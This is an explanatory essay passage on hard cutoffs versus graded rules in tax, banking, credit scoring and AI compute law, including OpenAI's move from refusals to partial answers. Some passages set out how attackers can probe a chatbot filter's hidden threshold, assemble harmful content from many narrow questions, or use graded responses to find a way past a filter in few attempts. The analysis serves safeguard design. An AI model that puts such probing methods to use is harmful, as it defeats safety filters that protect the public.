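Twenty random audits are too few to deter anyone, so everyone reports zero and the authority collects money only from the people it audits. The cutoff rule concentrates the same 20 audits on half the town, which is enough to make that half report honestly. The other half report €50,000 and pay €15,000 each. With 34 audits, random checks deter everyone and the cutoff loses its advantage.

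Leitner and Williams describe a similar result from a 2006 paper by Edward Lazear. If people respond only weakly to penalties, an authority that can monitor just a few activities may do better to announce which ones it monitors. Leitner and Williams also cite a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer that identifies conditions under which an employer gains by choosing at random between two ways of rewarding a worker.

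The cutoff rule would be hard to defend in public. The authority uses all 20 audits on honest people with lower incomes and finds nothing, while it never checks the 50 people who cheat. The person earning €80,000 evades €9,000 in tax, three times as much as the person earning €60,000. An authority that looked at its results would be tempted to move its auditors to the higher reports, and people with lower incomes could then start to cheat. Random audits spread the inconvenience more evenly and show the authority how much cheating there is among people it would not otherwise check.

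### How people find a hidden line

The people who apply a secret formula can leak or misuse it. Colombia's municipalities ran the scoring program in their own offices, so even without the pamphlet a clerk could have entered different answers and seen how the score changed.

Anyone who can make enough attempts can also work out a hidden threshold from the results. If a pass mark lies between 0 and 100, a person who learns only whether each attempt passed can find it to within one point in seven attempts, by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Drawing a new mark for every attempt would prevent this search, but anyone who kept trying would still pass eventually. Secrecy and randomness therefore work better for a yearly bank test than for a chatbot's filter, which users can try repeatedly.

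A secret threshold can also discourage more honest activity than a known one. An Italian trader who knows that the flat tax ends at €65,000 can safely earn €64,900. If the trader knew only that it ended somewhere between €60,000 and €70,000, they would have to stop at €60,000 to be safe. Banks that can't predict their capital requirement have a similar reason to hold more capital than they need, or to lend less.

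The law limits secrecy too. People generally have to be able to find out which duties apply to them. If California kept the compute threshold in SB 53 secret, a developer could not tell whether it had to publish a report. American agencies must also normally consult the public before they impose a general rule, as FinCEN found with its $200 reporting threshold.

Officials have more freedom not to disclose whom they will check. The IRS publishes its tax rates but keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns for audit. Germany publishes its size limits but not which year's tax return will count, which may be one reason firms there did not bunch just below the limits.

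### Lines that move with the field

A relative threshold depends on how a firm compares with others. For example, a law could cover the four AI developers with the largest training runs instead of every developer above 10²⁶ operations. Bank regulators already use a relative measure to score the largest global banks. Each bank's score depends on its share of the group's total, so the scores would stay the same if every bank doubled in size.

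A ranking still gives firms near the line a reason to shrink. If a law covers the four largest developers, and the fourth plans a run of 20 × 10²⁵ operations while the fifth plans 19 × 10²⁵, the fourth can escape the law by cutting its run by 6%. The fifth then takes its place, so the law still covers four developers. The fifth may cut its own run in response, and the two could keep undercutting each other until another cut would be worse for the firm making it than accepting the duty.

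Developers keep their training compute secret, so none could be sure of its own rank. A regulator would have to collect the figures and publish a list, probably based on the previous year's compute. That would give developers fair notice, but a fast-growing company could stay off the list for months. The regulator would also need to count affiliates' compute together, to stop a large developer from lowering its rank by dividing its training among them.

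Whether a ranking is suitable depends on the danger, as does the choice of index for bank asset limits. A ranking works well if the main concern is the few leading developers. But a law that covers only the four highest-ranked developers misses 16 if 20 can train a model capable of serious harm, and it still burdens four if none can.

If better algorithms cut everyone's compute needs to a tenth, every developer could fall below a fixed compute threshold, while the same four would remain on a list ranked by compute. But a developer that became much more efficient than its competitors, as Anthropic believes it has, could drop off the list even if its models were still among the most capable in the world.

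## When a graded response works better than a hard cutoff

The Fed's stress capital buffer rises with a bank's estimated losses, so a bank with a slightly worse test result must hold slightly more capital instead of losing its dividend. A compute law could also raise its requirements gradually. Under the hard cutoff in the earlier model of an AI developer, a training run at the threshold T costs K = $100 million, and any larger run adds a fixed compliance cost of $2 million, or 2% of K. Developers that would otherwise choose a run up to about 21% above the threshold then stop exactly at it.

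Suppose the law replaces this fixed cost with one that starts at zero and rises with each unit of compute above the threshold, reaching $2 million for a run twice the threshold. Each unit above the threshold then costs the developer 2% extra. The developer maximises

b·ln C − p·C − 0.02·p·(C − T),

and it stops buying compute when b/C = 1.02·p. Its best run is its preferred run divided by 1.02, unless that would fall below the threshold. Only developers that wanted to be less than 2% over the threshold stop at it. The notch has become a kink.

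| Preferred run | Run with the fixed cost | Run with the rising cost |
|---|---|---|
| $101 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $110 million | $100 million | $107.8 million |
| $120 million | $100 million | $117.6 million |
| $150 million | $150 million | $147.1 million |
| $300 million | $300 million | $294.1 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $980.4 million |

The rising cost nearly eliminates the clustering just below the threshold, but it doesn't reduce the total cut in compute. These six developers cut $31 million of compute under the fixed cost and about $34 million under the rising one, because the largest developer now trims its run too. But a developer loses almost nothing from a small trim, so the six together give up about $0.3 million in net benefits under the rising cost, compared with $2.4 million under the fixed one, not counting the compliance costs themselves. With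 eleven more developers of the largest size, the rising cost would also cause a greater loss of net benefits than the fixed one.

The rising cost also gives more developers a reason to understate their figures, though few have a strong one. Under the fixed cost, a developer with a $120 million run saves $2 million by recording $100 million, but nothing by recording $110 million. Under the rising cost, that developer saves $200,000 for every $10 million it leaves out, and so does a developer with a $1 billion run.

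Most graded rules rise in steps, and each step is a small notch. If the law splits the $2 million into four steps of $500,000, at runs costing $100 million, $130 million, $160 million and $200 million, developers bunch just below all four. The ranges of preferred spending from which developers cut back to avoid a step total about $49 million, compared with $21 million for the single notch. Each developer in those ranges gives up less, since none will sacrifice more than $500,000 of value to avoid a step. Similarly, when American regulators replaced the $50 billion bank threshold with smaller steps, a new cluster of banks appeared below $100 billion.

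### How much weight to put on a number people can change

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change the data before Jury applies the rule, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change.

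The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because this number predicts success. Parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose a place is worth $1,000 to every family, a book costs $20, and the school wants families that already had more than 100 books. If the cutoff is 100, any family with more than 50 books can reach it for less than $1,000. If the cutoff is 150, a family with 101 books will buy the 49 it needs for $980. A family with 99 books won't, because it would have to spend $1,020, more than the place is worth.

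A hard cutoff therefore sorts these families perfectly if the school knows the cost of cheating and that cost is the same for everyone, but it also makes many deserving families buy useless books. Hardt and colleagues show how to compute nearly optimal rules for a broad class of costs that includes this one, but prove that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

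The higher cutoff fails when some people can manipulate the number much more easily than others. A family that gets books free could start with none and still reach 150. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this situation. Suppose a bank sets a borrower's credit limit from a number

x = η + m·β·γ.

The bank wants to know η, which is what the number would be without gaming. The borrower's skill at gaming is γ, and m is how easy the number is to manipulate in general. The bank sets the limit at β·x plus a constant, where x is the number and β is the weight the bank gives it. A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile and the number less informative.

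Suppose, for example, that skill at gaming is unrelated to η and that m²·Var(γ) is 0.875 times Var(η). If the constant corrects for average gaming, the bank's mean squared error is (1 − β)² + 0.875·β⁴ times Var(η).

| Weight the bank uses | Weight that would fit the resulting data best | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A bank that ignores gaming starts with a weight of 1, finds that this weight fits the new data badly, and keeps adjusting it until it settles at 0.7. The bank would do better to commit to about 0.6, because near 0.7 a small cut in the weight barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces gaming. In their model of linear rules, Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than the one such a bank settles on.

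The bank then has to keep the weight at 0.6. The data are cleaner at that weight, so its analysts will point out that 0.76 would fit better, but using 0.76 would bring the gaming back. Competition makes it harder to stay at 0.6, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses good customers to rivals that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might intervene for this reason.

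Their result concerns how steep a slope should be and doesn't compare a slope with a cutoff. Tang, Ho and Liu come closer to that comparison in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*. They prove that for any non-linear rule, including any cutoff, some linear rule gives the decision-maker at least as good a result in the worst case. A cutoff could still do better on average.

### Going far beyond the line

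In a 1970 article on law enforcement, the economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. He used the term marginal deterrence for whatever discourages an offender from doing something worse. A hard cutoff provides no marginal deterrence, because it treats everyone above the line alike.

In the developer model, too, a developer that has decided to pay the fixed cost trains at its preferred size, and nothing in the law discourages it from going ten times over the threshold. The American banks that approached $10 billion in assets and then merged had an even stronger reason to go far over the threshold, because they needed the extra profit to cover the cost of crossing it.

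Under marginal deterrence, however, more people will commit small breaches, because a government has to keep the penalty for those fairly low to make the penalty for large ones higher. In the table above, the developer that wants a $110 million run stays at the threshold under the fixed cost but crosses it under the rising one. The rising cost is therefore a good choice if the harm grows with distance past the threshold, but a poor one if most of the harm comes from crossing at all.

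### A property tax that lost its jumps

Until December 2014, UK home buyers paid a single rate of stamp duty on the whole price. The rate was 1% for homes costing up to £250,000 and 3% for those just above, so an extra pound on the price could add £5,000 to the tax. As Ekins explains in *The UK Seeks to Reduce Tax Distortion in Their Housing Market*, the reform that month applied each rate only to the part of the price within its band, as income tax does.

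| Price of the home | Tax before the reform | Tax after it |
|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| £251,000 | £7,530 | £2,550 |
| £500,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| £501,000 | £20,040 | £15,050 |
| £2 million | £100,000 | £153,750 |

In *Housing market responses to transaction taxes*, Best and Kleven (2018) used the old notches to study every property sale in the UK from 2004 to 2012, and found that the tax strongly distorted the prices, number and timing of sales. Some of the price changes may have been on paper only, since a buyer and seller could agree on £249,000 for the house and an inflated price for the curtains.

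In *Limiting the distortionary impacts of transaction taxes*, Borbely (2018) examined price notches in Scotland, the dates on which the tax changed, and a move to a more progressive schedule. Borbely concluded that the price notches and the dates both distorted the market. Pakistan's income tax gives clearer evidence of the effect of removing notches, because the bunching there disappeared once kinks replaced them.

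A smooth distribution of house prices wouldn't show that the new tax does less damage overall, because people also respond to the level of the tax, even far from any notch. Microeconomic Insights' *The surprising power of tax stimulus to the housing market* reports that an earlier temporary tax cut raised monthly sales by 20% while it lasted, and that a later lull reversed only 30% of the gain. According to Ekins, the reform cut the tax for 98% of those who pay it but raised it sharply on the most expensive homes. An owner of a £2 million home may therefore be less willing to move than before, even with no jump in the tax near that price.

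### Paying Kenyans for how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that set credit limits based on how people use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise the limit. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app imitating these lenders and recruited more than 1,500 people in Nairobi.

In some weeks the researchers paid participants a flat amount, to see how they normally used their phones. In others they paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to see how easily people could change it. The number of texts people sent responded to payment 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during the working day. People also differed in skill, as Frankel and Kartik's model assumes. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour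 as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use looked like a high earner's, for example. They compared an ordinary statistical rule with one that accounted for gaming.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule, cents each | Gaming-resistant rule, cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing call | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Outgoing text | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming text | +0.065 | Not used |
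| Evening text | Not used | −0.121 |

Compared with the ordinary formula, the resistant formula gives much less weight to outgoing texts, which people can easily change, and nearly the same weight to calls, which are harder to change. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the goal. Across all the goals, showing people the ordinary formula increased its typical error by 23%. When people saw the resistant formula, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary formula kept secret. When both were shown, the resistant formula's error was 11% lower. For income alone, the advantage was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

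The result from Björkegren and colleagues is good evidence that a decision-maker should respond less to data that people can easily change. It doesn't show that a graded response works better than a hard cutoff, because both rules they compared were graded. They kept every payment between 50 and 1,000 shillings, but within those limits each extra call or text affected the amount.

The study includes one comparison with an all-or-nothing approach, in which a lender would drop every behaviour that is too easy to change and use the rest at full weight. In simulations for income and intelligence, Björkegren and colleagues found that this discarded useful information and that giving those behaviours less weight worked better. Another common approach, retraining an ordinary rule each time people adapt to it, came close to the resistant rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

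### Partial answers instead of refusals

AI developers used to train chatbots either to answer a question fully or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced this with a graded response in GPT-5. They illustrate what could go wrong with the old approach using a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter version asked for the same details. GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

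During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, h·s.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with the worst details removed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General principles and safety standards | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The best answer is as helpful as it can safely be. The safety score also creates marginal deterrence, because a slightly unsafe answer earns more than an extremely dangerous one that is just as helpful. A reward based only on whether the model correctly refused would be the same for both.

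Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, the model trained with the new method gave safer answers on dual-use prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and was about as safe as the other model on the rest. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

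Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Partial answers | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On a separate set of prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

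Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the automated scoring, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The human reviewers make the result more convincing because they applied their own standards. A larger gap is that the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Someone who deliberately asks twenty narrow questions and gets a safe partial answer to each may be able to assemble something that no single answer contains, which outright refusals would prevent.

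OpenAI kept a hard cutoff for one case. If a user states an intention to cause harm, GPT-5 is supposed to refuse even when the information is general and would normally be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) goes further and keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing, but makes the refusals more informative and constructive.

A company can also grade its response by user. OpenAI planned to limit access to the most powerful cyber tools of its Astra model. Such limits let security professionals do work that would be too risky to offer everyone. A company can also send borderline requests to a weaker model, so that honest users still get some help and dishonest ones get less. But tiers based on identity create a new threshold. If verified researchers get much stronger tools than everyone else, an attacker has good reason to fake credentials or steal a researcher's account.

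### Where a hard cutoff does better

A safeguard should have a hard cutoff where harm jumps suddenly. A bridge that collapses under 40 tonnes, for example, needs a weight limit rather than a toll that rises with weight. Danger doesn't jump this way at the training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶. Legislators chose the round number for convenience, and a duty that rose gradually around it would match the danger better.

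Some safeguards have no value when they are only partly applied. If a company keeps copies of a model's weights in ten data centres and secures five of them, a thief can steal the weights from one of the other five. A law that required protection for half the copies at one compute level and all of them at twice that level would therefore achieve nothing at the lower level. The strength of the protection can still increase gradually, because security that stops ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service has some value if it covers every copy. The rising cost in the developer model could have the same problem as partial coverage. A run of $117.6 million would pay for only about $350,000 of auditing, which would be too little if a useful audit costs $2 million.

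Officials can also bargain away a response that depends on their judgement. After the government moved to case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the head of the export bureau reportedly pressed staff to speed up approvals. A fixed limit gives a junior official a simple reason to refuse. But the limit on chip exports did not protect the policy as a whole, because the president could change it in return for a 25% fee. A graded response doesn't have to depend on judgement, though. The Fed calculates each bank's capital buffer from a formula, which leaves less room for bargaining than case-by-case review, although a bank can ask the Fed to reconsider the result.

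Simplicity matters most where staff must apply a rule millions of times. A bank teller can compare a deposit with $10,000 without training. Suppose the Treasury instead asked for more information as the sum rose, and this added five minutes to each of the roughly 18 million currency transaction reports that institutions file in a year. That would take 1.5 million extra hours of work, or about 700 full-time jobs. A complicated formula is practical for a stress test of a few dozen large banks, but not for cash reports.

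The last condition concerns opponents who can try repeatedly. Suppose an attacker can get past a filter only by getting ten yes-or-no choices of wording right. If the filter simply blocks every wrong combination, the attacker may need as many as 1,024 attempts. If it also reveals how many of the ten choices are right, the attacker can change one at a time and needs at most 11. A chatbot whose answers become gradually vaguer as a request becomes more dangerous reveals some of this information. The company can limit the leak by showing users only two or three kinds of response and keeping a detailed score for internal uses, such as deciding which accounts to investigate.

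### A low line for reports and a high one for controls

Many rules combine the two designs by requiring information at a low threshold and imposing controls at a higher one. Google DeepMind does this internally with alert thresholds set below its critical levels.

A compute law could require a one-page notice for any run above 10²⁵ operations and full duties only above 10²⁶. At the rental prices used earlier, a run at the lower threshold costs about $17 million. If the notice costs $20,000 to prepare, the developer model predicts that developers would shrink a run to avoid it only if the run was planned at up to about 5% over that threshold. The notices would show regulators how many developers report 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the upper threshold, and regulators could ask those developers for their original plans. FinCEN has no comparable information about cash deposits just below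 its own reporting threshold.

The reporting threshold works only while reporting puts little burden on the people it covers. The 2023 chip rules included a notification tier, but Nvidia designed three chips to avoid even that.

Officials can also weaken the incentive to stay just below a published line by keeping the power to act there, as the European Commission does with models trained using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Because the duties still apply by default above the line, this approach keeps most of the simplicity of a fixed number, and officials can't exempt a large model by doing nothing. But it depends on the Commission using its power. If the Commission never designates a model below the line, developers will learn to treat 10²⁵ as an ordinary cutoff.
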